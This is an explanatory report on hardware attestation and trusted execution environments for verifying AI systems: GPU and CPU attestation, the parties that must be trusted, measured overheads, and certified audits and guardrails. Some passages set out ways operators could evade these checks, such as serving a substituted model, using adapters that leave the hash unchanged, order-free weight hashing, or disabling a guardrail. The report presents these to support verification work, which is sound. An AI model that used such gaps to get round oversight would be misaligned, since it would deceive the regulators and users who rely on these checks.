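# Hardware Attestation and Patented Verification Systems for Governing AI

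## What is hardware attestation, and why use it to govern AI?

In hardware attestation, a computer chip signs a statement about itself that someone elsewhere can check. The statement may cover the chip's identity, the software it runs or its location. The signing key is kept inside the hardware, where the owner can't reach it, so a valid signature is evidence that the statement came from the chip and not from its operator. The technique is more than twenty years old and began as a defence against malware on PCs. Since about 2023, researchers and some governments have considered using it to govern artificial intelligence (AI).

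Proponents want to use hardware attestation to govern AI because claims about AI systems are hard to check. A company can tell a regulator, a customer or a foreign government which model it runs, in which country and under what safeguards, but they have no good way to verify this.

A customer who pays for a model by name receives only text, so the provider can answer some requests with a cheaper model and bill for the advertised one. Statistical tests catch some of these substitutions. *API-TAIL* (2026), a method from TokenRhythm Technologies, scores each answer by how surprising it would be coming from the advertised model, corrects for the settings that honest providers vary, and counts the answers that still look odd. In simulated audits of 200 requests, with a tenth of them diverted, it caught the main substitutes 33% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the request settings.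 Even with 400 requests, it never detected one substitute, the previous release of the same model family, served from the developer's own platform with default settings. The auditor also needs a copy of the advertised model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), which the makers of closed models do not release.

False labelling already appears to happen. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 "shadow APIs", third-party services that claim to resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5. Researchers had used these services in 187 papers. Zhang and colleagues audited three representative services and found evidence consistent with false claims about which model was answering.

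Regulators mostly rely on what AI companies report about themselves. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues that self-reporting does not replace outside verification. The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) pointed out that even after a thorough safety test, nothing guarantees that a developer who trained a model to meet safety requirements then deployed that same model.

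Rival states have more at stake and less goodwill towards each other. An article in Lawfare, a national-security publication, likens the task to arms control. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a survey for non-specialists, David (in Somerville) (2026) notes that each party to a treaty restricting AI would have an incentive to cheat. The verification tools are not ready, so he thinks a pause on training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. With working tools, the data centres could resume operating.

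### The parts of an attestation

Every attestation has a prover, which makes a claim about its hardware or AI system, and a verifier, which checks the claim. In January 2023, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues set out a common vocabulary for the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*. They call the prover the "attester".

The prover's device sends the verifier a signed report called a quote. The quote contains measurements, which are cryptographic hashes of firmware, software, model weights or data. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number of fixed length, and changing one character of the file gives a completely different number. The verifier compares each measurement with a reference value, a known-good hash obtained beforehand, usually from the manufacturer. If they match, the device is running the expected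 code.

Attestation depends on the key that signs the quote and the small piece of fixed code that takes the first measurement, which together form the root of trust. The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019), an industry specification, describes roots of trust as elements that "must be trusted because misbehavior is not detectable". A verifier can examine the certificate that the manufacturer issued for the device's key, along with any expert evaluation of the design. Accepting the certificate means trusting the manufacturer's claim that the chip is genuine and protects its key properly. When a government is checking a rival, the manufacturer may well be a company in the rival's country.

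In *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), the Trusted Computing Group stresses that the verifier must also grant or withhold some privilege based on the result. If it only records the quotes in a log that nobody reads, attestation has no effect on security.

### A worked example: measured boot

The oldest use of these parts is measured boot, which records every piece of software that a computer loads as it starts. Osborn and Challener (2013), in *Trusted Platform Module Evolution*, describe how it works with a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a cheap security chip on the motherboard. The TPM contains special registers that software cannot set directly. Software can only "extend" a register: the TPM joins the old value to the new measurement, hashes the result and stores that as the new value. With $H$ for the hash function, $R$ for the register and $m$ for a measurement,

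$$R_{\text{new}} = H(R_{\text{old}} \,\|\, m),$$

where the double bar means "written one after the other".

As a simplified example, suppose the hash is just the remainder after dividing by 97, and the register starts at 00. The firmware's measurement is 12, the bootloader's (the program that loads the operating system) is 45, and the operating system's is 30. On a second machine, someone has altered the bootloader, so its measurement is 52.

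| Component | Approved machine | Machine with altered bootloader |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 0012 → 12 | 0012 → 12 |
| Bootloader | 1245 → 81 | 1252 → 88 |
| Operating system | 8130 → 79 | 8830 → 3 |

The verifier expects 79 and gets 3. The operating system is identical on both machines, but the change one step earlier alters the final value. Order also affects the result, since loading the same three components with the last two swapped gives 49. One register can therefore summarise a start-up sequence of any length.

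The altered bootloader could record a false measurement of what it loads next. But it cannot erase its own measurement, because each component measures the next one before handing over control, so the firmware had already entered the 52. It could only hide the change by inventing a later measurement that returns the register to 79. This is easy with the toy hash (a false operating-system measurement of 09 does it), but nobody knows a feasible way to find such a number with a real cryptographic hash. No earlier code can measure the first code in the chain, which is why Osborn and Challener want it completely write-protected.

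Measured boot records which software runs but does not block bad software. The verifier decides how to respond to the record. A matching hash does not mean that the software is good, because a hash identifies a program without describing what it does. The Trusted Computing Group gives the example of a state that compels a cloud company to install a compromised build. The hash will match whatever the company declares, so the customer learns nothing from the match. A hash becomes informative once an auditor has reviewed the code behind it or the company has published the program for anyone to inspect.

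### Why the verifier sends a random number

The signature on a quote stays valid forever. An operator could therefore cheat by running the approved software on Monday, saving the quote, loading different software on Tuesday and sending Monday's quote again.

To prevent this, the verifier starts each check by sending a nonce, a new, unpredictable random number. The TPM hashes the nonce together with its register values and signs the result. If someone reuses Monday's quote on Tuesday, the check fails because the quote contains the old nonce.

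Birkholz and colleagues point out that the nonce shows only that the signature is recent. The device may have taken the measurements long before, for instance when it started up. If an attacker takes over a running program without causing a new measurement, the next quote will be fresh but show no sign of the attack. The verifier also needs to know that the quote came from the machine in question, because an operator could otherwise forward the nonce to a second, compliant machine and present its quote as the first machine's.

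### From recording software to isolating it

A TPM is a passive component that stores and signs what other components send it and cannot run arbitrary programs. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that isolates code and data from the machine's own operator and can usually attest to what it is running. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) defines a TEE by three properties: outsiders cannot read the data in use inside it, alter that data, or alter the code. Outsiders include the operating system, the system administrators and the owner of the building.

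Cloud computing created much of the demand, as MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* explains, because a cloud customer's software runs on a machine that somebody else controls. Commercial versions are common. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* lists products from Intel, AMD, Arm, IBM and Amazon, among others, and Nvidia offers a service that checks quotes from its graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. (RAND's page also records a second meaning of "attestation", common in corporate compliance, where it is a document approving the use of a model. No chip need be involved.)

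Unlike a plain TPM, a TEE would let a company run an agreed check on its model and give the verifier the result and a quote for the code that produced it, without revealing the weights or the data. But while cloud customers generally want protection from curious staff and hackers, a treaty verifier wants protection from the machine's owner, who may be a government with a laboratory and plenty of time. The Confidential Computing Consortium says that TEEs do not aim to resist sophisticated physical attacks, such as probing a chip under an electron microscope.

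### Why chips attract governance proposals

Anyone who has a model's weights can copy the file, but advanced AI chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, and large training runs need buildings full of them. According to the United Nations, one company, TSMC in Taiwan, manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, so a verification system would need the cooperation of only a few firms.

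Some writers call this "physical-layer governance", a phrase with no settled definition. "Physical layer" here means chips, circuit boards and data-centre equipment. Network engineers use the term for the lowest level of a communications system, which carries bits as electrical, optical or radio signals.

The technology is also familiar. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives everyday examples. Apple's iPhones use security hardware to block unauthorised applications, Google remotely checks that the chips in its data centres have not been compromised, and many video games use the TPM to catch cheats. The paper calls such functions hardware-enabled mechanisms, meaning functions in or attached to AI hardware that report on or restrict its use. Attestation is a reporting mechanism.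 Mechanisms that restrict use include chips that stop working without a valid licence and flexHEG, a proposed secure processor that would enforce agreed rules on the chip it guards.

Counting chips is harder in practice than in principle. CNAS describes a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller and installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors before shipping them to China. At the time, exporters and the US Commerce Department had no reliable way of knowing who held a chip after export, which is an argument for building reporting into the chips themselves. Attestation does not solve another problem CNAS raises, which is that as chips and algorithms improve, a given dangerous capability takes less hardware, so rules that work through chips have to cover more and more of them.

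### From trusted computing to AI policy

The idea began as a response to the malware of the late 1990s. Antivirus software ran on the same machine, with the same privileges, as the programs it was meant to catch, so a successful intruder could switch it off. Computer makers wanted a place outside main memory to record what was running. Their industry consortium, the Trusted Computing Group, designed the TPM to add no more than a dollar to the price of a PC. Osborn and Challener report that by 2013, most business PCs of the previous decade had one.

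National politics affected TPMs early on. According to Osborn and Challener, China, which required home-grown encryption in commercial products, developed its own version of the TPM, while Russia banned TPMs altogether. Americans also had reason to be suspicious because of the Clipper chip, a National Security Agency encryption device from the 1990s with a back door for government officials. CNAS still cites the chip as the example to avoid.

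The idea entered AI policy in 2023. That October, while tightening its controls on chip exports to China, the US Commerce Department asked for proposals for hardware that could limit the training of large models and suggested it might exempt such chips. A month later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, and the start-up Mithril Security published a demonstration in which one party leases a model to another without handing over readable weights. The model ran in a TEE on the borrower's machine, which also reported how much the borrower used the model and gave the lender an off switch. The demonstration used ordinary Intel processors, which were too slow for serious use, and its developers acknowledged that they had not yet dealt with some hardware attacks. In December 2024 CNAS recommended government funding for research and favoured starting with country-level location checks. It also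 suggested that the hardware could help enforce the reporting rules in President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked the following month.

### Patents, applications and claims

Chip companies and independent inventors have also filed for patents on ideas of this kind, including one from Nvidia on locating a chip. A patent is a government-granted right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention in that government's territory for a limited time, generally twenty years from filing. In exchange, the inventor publishes how the invention works. Patent offices normally publish an application after eighteen months, whether or not they will ever grant it, and the applicant cannot use it to stop anyone until it is granted. Most of the text is description, which may discuss every use the inventor can imagine. The numbered claims at the end define what is legally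 protected, and a product generally infringes only if it has every element of at least one claim. A filing might spend fifty pages describing a worldwide inspection system for AI but claim only a particular way of signing a log entry, in which case the patent would give no rights over the rest of the system. Examiners check whether the claimed invention is new, not obvious and described well enough for a specialist to reproduce, but they do not ordinarily build it. Even a granted patent is therefore weak evidence that a system works, and an application is weaker still.

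## How does an AI chip prove its identity and its software?

A current Nvidia data-centre GPU can sign a report on its identity and firmware, using a key that Nvidia has certified. Nvidia publishes the reference values for checking the report. It introduced the feature in 2023 with its Hopper chips. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) describes Hopper as the first GPU family to support a trusted execution environment (TEE).

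Nvidia has published only an outline of what happens inside the chip. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the rest in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* by intercepting messages between Nvidia's software and an H100, a Hopper GPU. Intel (2026) documents the same externally visible checks for the B200, a newer Blackwell GPU.

### One attestation from start to finish

Suppose a customer rents a server with a B200 and wants to check the GPU before sending it any data.

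The chip's identity comes from a unique secret, the Device Identity Key, which the factory burns into fuses that nobody can rewrite. Nvidia issues a certificate for the matching public key, which anyone can use to check the chip's signatures but not to forge them.

The GPU signs its reports with a second key, the attestation key, rather than with the Device Identity Key. When the GPU starts, permanent boot code loads and authenticates the first piece of replaceable firmware. The GPU then combines its fused secret with measurements of that firmware to derive the attestation key, so altered firmware would produce a different key. The Device Identity Key signs a certificate for the attestation key, which lets a verifier trace the attestation key back to the Device Identity Key.

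The customer's verifier, a program in a virtual machine (VM) on the rented server, first collects a chain of five certificates. The GPU supplies the certificates for the attestation key and the device. The Nvidia driver, the software through which the VM controls the GPU, supplies the other three: one for the Nvidia authority that provisioned the chip, one for the chip model and one for Nvidia's root authority. The verifier replaces the root certificate with its own copy, because a compromised driver could otherwise supply a false root and a matching chain of false certificates.

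The verifier also checks with an Nvidia server whether Nvidia has revoked any of these certificates, as it might after a key leaked. In Intel's sample output, the chip's certificates are valid until 31 December 9999, so revocation is the only practical way to withdraw trust from a chip.

Next, the verifier sends a nonce and the GPU returns a signed report containing it. According to Gu and colleagues, the report has 64 measurement records, each with a hash of a component such as firmware or a configuration setting. It also gives the version numbers of the driver and the VBIOS, which is the firmware stored on the GPU board. The verifier uses the version numbers to download the matching reference manifests, which are signed lists of the correct measurements for each release. Anyone can query Nvidia's manifest server, and an IETF wiki page shows how. The GPU fails verification if any measurement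 differs from the permitted values. Otherwise, the customer can set it to accept work.

Customers can run these checks themselves or send the evidence to the Nvidia Remote Attestation Service, which checks it and returns the result as a signed token. A third party that needs the result then only has to check Nvidia's signature. However, Nvidia collects the IP address and the unique identity of each GPU that its service checks.

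### What the token contains

The token is a list of named fields, which Nvidia calls claims (unrelated to patent claims). Nvidia's *GPU Claims* defines about thirty for each GPU. The sample values here come from Intel's example token for a Blackwell chip. The first four names omit the prefix "x-nvidia-gpu-attestation-report-".

| Field | Sample value | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| nonce-match | true | The GPU produced the report for this request |
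| signature-verified | true | The signature on the report is valid |
| cert-chain | valid; revocation status "good" | The certificates are valid and Nvidia has not revoked them |
| cert-chain-fwid-match | true | The firmware identifier in the certificate agrees with the report |
| measres | success | The measurements match Nvidia's reference manifests |
| secboot | true | Secure boot is on, so the GPU starts only authenticated firmware |
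| dbgstat | disabled | The debugging functions, which could expose or alter the chip's internal state, are off |
| hwmodel | GB100 | The hardware model |
| ueid | a 48-digit number | Which individual chip this is |

Other fields give the driver version and record whether the verifier fetched and authenticated each manifest. The overall result field combines the checks into a single true or false value for all the GPUs in the request.

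In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a user reported that the GPU still passed attestation after they modified the driver. The reply explained that the "driver" measurements cover the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU. Nvidia's attestation does not check the driver itself, which runs on the server's main processor (CPU).

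### Why the CPU has to be checked too

A GPU report contains no measurement of the driver, which is a serious gap. The driver negotiates the keys that encrypt traffic between the CPU and the GPU, so a malicious driver could leak those keys. The customer's data and model also pass through the VM on their way to the GPU, and if the operator can read or alter them there, even a genuine GPU with perfect firmware does not protect them.

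Composite attestation closes much of this gap by checking the GPU together with a TEE on the CPU. One such TEE, Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), encrypts the VM's memory with keys that the operator's software never holds. It also produces a quote that reports measurements of the VM's initial contents and the software it loads afterwards, using registers that work like those in a TPM. If the VM's image includes the driver, a modified driver changes the measurements. AMD processors offer a similar feature called SEV-SNP.

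Intel's attestation service handles the two checks as follows:

1. A client program in the VM collects a quote from the CPU and a report from each GPU, up to eight in one request.
2. Intel verifies the CPU's quote and forwards the GPU reports to Nvidia.
3. Nvidia verifies the reports and returns a signed token.
4. Intel checks Nvidia's signature and places Nvidia's token inside its own.

If Nvidia's service is down, Intel issues no token. Intel also offers a local verifier that takes over step 3, but it still needs Nvidia's reference manifests and revocation data.

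Two valid results could still come from chips in different machines. The VM's software can rule this out because its driver both fetches the GPU's report and sets up the encrypted connection to that GPU. But the verifier has to know that the software does this correctly.

*EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), a draft written for Microsoft, Intel and Nvidia, proposes a standard format for composite results. An optional field records whether the components are provably bound to each other, as "true", "false" or "unknown". Under the draft, a customer should release secrets only if every component passes and the binding holds. The result is valid only for the moment when the verifier collected the evidence, and the operator must not be able to attach another GPU afterwards.

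The draft also assumes that GPUs do not share confidential data directly over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs. Large models usually run across several GPUs that exchange data constantly, so the draft leaves out much of what AI governance would need to cover.

Newer hardware makes the binding problem larger. One Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 rack combines 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the switches that connect them. In a June 2026 conference talk, Nertney and Gilson (2026), who work on attestation at Nvidia, listed binding such parts together and inconsistent implementations by different companies among the problems the industry still has to solve.

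### Who has to be trusted

Composite attestation relies on other parties, mainly the chip makers, so a customer has to trust the cloud operator much less.

| Step | Trusted party | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Placing and certifying the chip's key | Nvidia and its manufacturers | Someone certifies a key that exists outside any chip, and ordinary software poses as a GPU |
| Starting the GPU and measuring its firmware | Nvidia, as designer of the boot code | The GPU signs false measurements |
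| Publishing reference manifests | Nvidia | A manifest approves firmware with a hidden function |
| Reporting revocations | Nvidia | A compromised chip keeps its good status, or a sound chip loses it |
| Issuing the token | Nvidia, and Intel for a composite token | The service signs a false result |
| Measuring the VM | Intel or AMD | The quote hides an altered driver |
| Choosing reference values for the VM | The customer or an auditor | The verifier accepts software that nobody has reviewed properly |

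A customer who runs the checks locally no longer depends on the token service. The other dependencies in the table remain, and Nvidia is the trusted party in four of them. Trusting Nvidia is often acceptable for a cloud customer, who already relies on its hardware, but less so for a government checking a rival.

Outside experts also have limited means of checking Nvidia's design, even though the GPU is on general sale. Gu and colleagues could not establish which of two security processors inside the GPU produces the report, because an Nvidia talk named one and Nvidia's patents name the other. Which one it is makes no difference to security, because users have to trust both anyway.

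### Support across vendors in late 2026

Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists support for confidential computing on Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin, its three latest generations of data-centre GPU. Large companies already use the feature. Google Cloud, for example, combines it with Intel TDX to host part of Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which runs Apple's AI features on remote servers.

Tenants cannot always use the attestation a chip supports. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, note that many rented accelerators give an ordinary tenant no way to request the vendor's attestation. They propose a substitute that needs no vendor key. A program times how quickly different parts of the GPU reach different regions of memory and uses the pattern of timings as a fingerprint of the chip.

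The other large vendors differ mainly in what their systems measure and who can check the result.

| Accelerator | Source of the evidence | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin | A key in each GPU | GPU firmware, against Nvidia's public manifests |
| AMD MI455X | An identity in each GPU | GPU identity and state, with a known weakness in integrity |
| Google TPU, from the sixth generation | Factory-installed keys bound to Google's Titan security chip | Published hashes of server programs; inspection of the attestation evidence was still planned in November 2025 |
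| Amazon Trainium2 | Amazon's virtualisation software | The VM's boot software, but not the accelerator's firmware |

AMD (2026) lists device-level and runtime attestation for its MI455X. The GPU's identity follows DICE, an industry standard in which a device derives its keys from a built-in secret and a hash of the first code it runs. Nvidia's chips derive their keys in much the same way. But according to ServeTheHome's *AMD Helios MI400 System Architecture at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), AMD warned in a presentation footnote that a malicious hypervisor (the software that manages a server's VMs) can undermine some integrity guarantees on the current chip, although data and models stay confidential. This may be tolerable for a customer who mainly wants privacy. It would be a bigger problem for a regulator, who needs to know that nobody has tampered with the computation, because the company under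 inspection controls the hypervisor.

Google uses attestation mostly to check its own machines. *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (Google, 2025) describes a "hardened TPU platform" that the company considers comparable to a typical TEE. Servers receive the credentials to handle private data only if their measurements match Google's internal reference values, so Google is both prover and verifier. Google commissioned an outside review from the security firm NCC Group (2025), which took 100 person-days and covered the TPU platform but not the AMD-based platform that protects the CPU side.

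In September 2025, AWS (2025) introduced a scheme that lets a customer confirm that a VM started from an approved image. Amazon's hypervisor signs the measurements used for this check. AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents* lists registers for boot code, boot settings and the operating system, but none for accelerator firmware. Amazon keeps the registers for the earliest boot code at fixed values so that it can update that code without breaking customers' checks, but this also prevents customers from detecting changes to the code. In July 2026, AWS's *Requirements for using NitroTPM with Amazon EC2 instances* included Trainium2 servers but not Trainium3. Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* that Amazon has since moved on to Trainium4, which its chief executive presented on 1 December 2026.

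### What it costs in speed

The measured overhead comes from encrypting data on its way to and between GPUs. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same jobs on one server with eight B200 GPUs, first with confidential computing on and then with it off. They did not time attestation or the start-up of the protected VM.

| Workload | Slowdown |
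|---|---|
| Running a model on one GPU, with patched and well-configured software | under 1% |
| Running a 229-billion-parameter model on four GPUs | about 1.5% |
| Running the same model on eight GPUs | about 3% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |
| Running a model with unsuitable software settings or workloads | 30–40% |

The worst slowdowns from encryption when running models come largely from how the CPU sends work to the GPU. Each instruction to start a task took 3.45 microseconds without encryption and 15.7 with it. In a synthetic test that sent about 181 of these instructions for each step of text generation, encryption made each step take 2.41 times as long. When Asad and Grunseid bundled the instructions into one, encryption made each step take 1.04 times as long.

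Bundling does not remove the slowdown in training, which comes from encrypting the data that GPUs exchange. If the same percentage held for a 100-day training run, the run would take roughly 10 to 15 days longer. But the largest runs use many servers, and Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers. Nvidia advertises that Vera Rubin performs close to unencrypted systems across a whole rack.

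### What the report leaves out

Neither a GPU's report nor Nvidia's GPU claims identify the model the chip runs, the user or the purpose of the work. If a hospital used a B200 to read X-rays and a laboratory used another to train a prohibited model, both chips could have the same firmware and pass every check. Their tokens would differ in the nonce and the chip's identity number, but would not show which chip was doing which work. The "ear_nvidia_purpose" field in the draft by Kostal and colleagues records the purpose of the attestation, not the purpose of the computing work, so that nobody can reuse a result from one kind of check in another.

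The CPU's quote can reveal more, because it includes a measurement of the software in the VM. It also has 64 free bytes where that software could put a hash of a larger file, such as the model's weights, but the verifier would then have to trust the software to hash the weights it actually uses. An operator can also leave some chips out, since valid tokens from the GPUs it presents give no information about any it keeps elsewhere.

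## Can hardware prove which model ran and how it behaved?

Hardware can help prove that a particular model produced an answer or got a particular score on a test, but it cannot prove that the model is safe.

A chip's own report does not identify the model, so these proofs also depend on software. A program running in a TEE hashes the model's weights, runs the model and adds the hashes of the weights and the result to the quote. The chip signs the quote, which also contains a measurement of the program. A verifier who has reviewed the program's code can then confirm that it hashes the same weights it runs.

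| Claim | What the signed record has to contain | What attestation contributes |
|---|---|---|
| This model produced this answer | Hashes of the weights, prompt and answer | Strong evidence, if the hardware is sound |
| This model got this score on this test | Hashes of the weights, test code and test questions, plus the score | Strong evidence, if the hardware is sound |
| This model is safe | Nobody has an agreed measurement of safety | Evidence of which tests and filters ran |

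### Workload certificates and property attestation

A workload certificate is a signed record that links a particular output, evaluation or trained model to the code, weights and data that produced it. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, set out the general form. A public program $f$ runs in a TEE on a public input $x$ and a secret input $s$, and produces the result $r = f(x, s)$. When the program loads, the TEE records its measurement $m$. The program then hashes the input and the result, and the hardware signs both values:

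$$d = H(x, r), \qquad \sigma = \text{Sign}(m, d).$$

The verifier computes $m$ from the program's published code and $d$ from the input and result, and checks the signature $\sigma$. The secret input does not appear in the certificate. If the secret is a model's weights, the program must include their hash, or the certificate will not show which model ran.

Property attestation uses the same method to certify facts about a model or its training data. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning Property Attestations using TEEs*, describe certificates for:

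- a dataset's make-up, such as its ratio of men to women
- the data and settings used to train a model
- a model's accuracy, fairness or robustness on a test set
- the model and input behind a particular output.

A verifier can combine certificates that contain the same hash. If one certificate shows that model M was trained on dataset D, and another shows that M produced an answer, the verifier can conclude that the answer came from a model trained on D.

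Signing takes almost no time, and the main overhead comes from running the work inside the TEE. When Duddu and colleagues trained a small image-recognition model in an Intel TEE, starting the TEE took 36.5 seconds, training took 514 seconds and producing the certificate took 0.005 seconds.

The same group's *Laminator* (2024) combines these certificates into "property cards", a verifiable version of the model cards that developers publish to describe their models. *PAL\*M* (2026) extends the approach to large generative models, using Intel TDX and Nvidia's H100. It also handles training datasets stored on disks outside the TEE and sampled in random order. For these it uses a multiset hash, which the program can update item by item and which doesn't depend on the order of the items.

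*DeepAttest*, an earlier system proposed by Chen, Fu and colleagues in 2019, checks whether a model has permission to run on a device. The device maker adjusts the weights of approved models to encode a secret fingerprint of the device. A TEE on the device extracts the fingerprint and stops the model if a single bit is wrong. The commercial aim was to make customers buy their models from the device maker.

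At the time, running a whole model inside a TEE was about 12 times slower than on an unprotected processor. Intel's TEE had only 128 MB of memory, less than some image models needed. DeepAttest copied only the marked layer, about a tenth of the weights in the models tested, into the TEE. Checking once every 100 images added an average of 7.2% to running time on a CPU and 4.4% on a simulated GPU. But the check only controls what runs on the device and gives an outsider no record of an output or a test score.

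### Attestable Audits: certifying a test score

AI developers are reluctant to give auditors their weights. Auditors may also want to hide their test questions, because a developer could train its model on them. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use a TEE to run the test without either side seeing the other's secrets:

1. The TEE starts from a public software image and creates a pair of encryption keys. The hardware signs the public key together with measurements of the image, so both sides can check which software will receive their files.
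2. The developer uploads the encrypted model, and the auditor uploads the encrypted test code and questions.
3. The software runs the test in a sandbox, which stops the model or the test code from interfering with the record.
4. The software hashes the model, and hashes the test code and questions together. The hardware signs the hashes.
5. The software publishes the score and the signed record in a public log, and the TEE shuts down.

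According to the paper's text, the signed record in step 4 also covers the score, but the pseudocode signs only the two hashes and publishes the score separately. A working system would have to sign the score too, or somebody could attach a different score to a genuine record.

The prototype used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a type of TEE that has no GPU and little memory. The researchers therefore compressed the model, Llama-3.1-8B, to four bits per weight, a process called quantisation. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (summarising news articles) and ToxicChat (user messages, some of which try to provoke toxic replies).

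| | Compressed model in the TEE | Compressed model on a CPU without a TEE | Uncompressed model on a GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Tokens (word fragments) per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |

Running the test in the TEE cost 2.2 times as much as running it on an ordinary CPU, mainly because the TEE needed a larger server. Running without a GPU added far more to the cost. Based on the prices in the table, the TEE run cost about 48 times as much as the GPU run. The paper's introduction gives the prototype's cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that ratio matches the CPU run without a TEE.

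These figures are out of date for anyone who can use a confidential GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expected such GPUs to reduce the overhead to about five times. The small slowdowns that Asad and Grunseid measured on well-configured Blackwell GPUs suggest the overhead could now be much lower.

The score applies only to the compressed model. The software can compress the model inside a TEE and certify that the compressed version came from the full model, which lets the developer serve the full model and cite the audit. But this certification does not show that the two behave alike. In the prototype, their MMLU scores differed by 7.5 percentage points, although the GPU run also allowed longer inputs.

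Outsiders also have to trust that the auditor chose a good test. They see a hash of the questions, which identifies the test but doesn't let them judge its quality.

### What happens when the developer fine-tunes the model

Suppose an auditor tests a model whose only weights are 31, 47 and 08, stored in a file as 314708. The toy hash used earlier is the remainder after dividing by 97, so the file's hash is 40. The auditor certifies that the model with hash 40 passed.

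The developer then fine-tunes the model, training it a little more on customer-service conversations. This changes the middle weight from 47 to 48, so the new file is 314808 and its hash is 43. If the developer loads this file into a TEE that accepts only the audited model, as in *Attestable Audits*, the software finds the mismatch and shuts down before it accepts a prompt.

The mismatch shows that the file changed but not whether the change matters. Fine-tuning might have made the model more polite or stopped it from refusing dangerous requests, and either would change the hash. The developer could pay for another audit, or it could fine-tune the model inside a TEE and get a certificate that model 43 came from model 40 and a particular set of conversations. The auditor would then know what the developer did, but the old score would still apply only to model 40.

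The more dangerous error is when the hash matches even though the model's behaviour has changed. Developers often save fine-tuning as a small separate file, called an adapter, which they load on top of the original weights. If the software hashes only the original weights, the hash still matches.

In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, written during a MIRI fellowship, Gloria Z warns about two other weak ways of hashing a model. A developer who wants to hide the model's architecture might leave the order of the weights unspecified. The weights 31, 47, 08 and 47, 31, 08 would then have the same hash, although they make different models. (Ignoring order is fine when hashing a training dataset.) The software might also hash the weights before compressing them for the chip, and so miss any later change. An attacker could exploit either weakness without breaking the hash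 function.

### Linking the audited model to the one that answers

An audit helps users only if they can tell that the audited model is the one answering them. *Attestable Audits* uses a second TEE to show this. Software in the TEE downloads the audit record from the public log and includes it in the TEE's first quote. The developer loads the model, and the software checks that the model's hash matches the record.

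The user's software verifies the quote and encrypts the prompt so that only the TEE can read it. The user receives the answer with a signed record of the model's hash, the prompt, the answer and the audit score. A reseller that secretly used a cheaper model could not produce this record. The user could show the record to a regulator. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use such records in court to prove that an audited model was driving at the time of an accident.

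Someone still has to review the software in the TEE and confirm that its published source code produces the measured image. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) points out that if users can't audit the software that handles their data, they have to trust the model's owner as well as the company hosting the model.

The record also leaves out anything that the software does not measure, and a model's behaviour depends on more than its weights:

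- **Prompts.** Most AI products give the model hidden instructions, called a system prompt. In the toxicity test described above, the system prompt told the model to be a helpful assistant. The same weights might produce more toxic replies under different instructions.
- **Settings.** Gloria Z cites a security audit of WhatsApp's private AI service by the firm Trail of Bits, which warned about feature flags, environment variables and launch options that the measurement did not cover. Tinfoil, another private AI service, includes a configuration file in the measurement and has the first program to run enforce it.
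- **Tools and outside services.** A user might run an AI agent in a TEE and verify every line of its code. If the agent sends its prompts to a model on another company's servers, the attestation does not cover that model.

Developers can close some of these gaps by hashing more components, such as the system prompt or the list of tools, but they cannot hash in advance what a website or a remote service will return.

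### Proof-of-Guardrail: certifying a safety filter

A guardrail is a filter that checks an AI system's inputs, actions or replies against safety rules. A developer could advertise a guardrail and then switch it off to save money, and users could not tell. Jin and colleagues use attestation to show that a particular guardrail ran before the user received a reply.

The developer puts a public program containing the guardrail into a TEE, which measures it. The developer's private agent loads afterwards, unmeasured by the hardware. All the agent's exchanges with its model pass through the public program, which applies the guardrail to inputs, tool calls and replies. The hardware then signs the program's measurement and a hash of the reply. Anyone can check the signature against the published code, while the agent's instructions stay secret.

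The researchers tested this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They simulated cheating by altering the guardrail's code (10 trials), the signed record (100 trials) and the reply (100 trials). Verification caught every attempt. Running in the TEE made the guardrails and replies 25–38% slower. Signing took about 100 milliseconds, and verification took 5. The server cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, because the TEE needed much more memory.

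The signed record did not cover the AI models involved. The agent used GPT-5.1, and the content guardrail used Llama Guard 3 to judge whether messages were safe, both through outside services. The public program can prove that it contacted the genuine service, but not which weights the service used.

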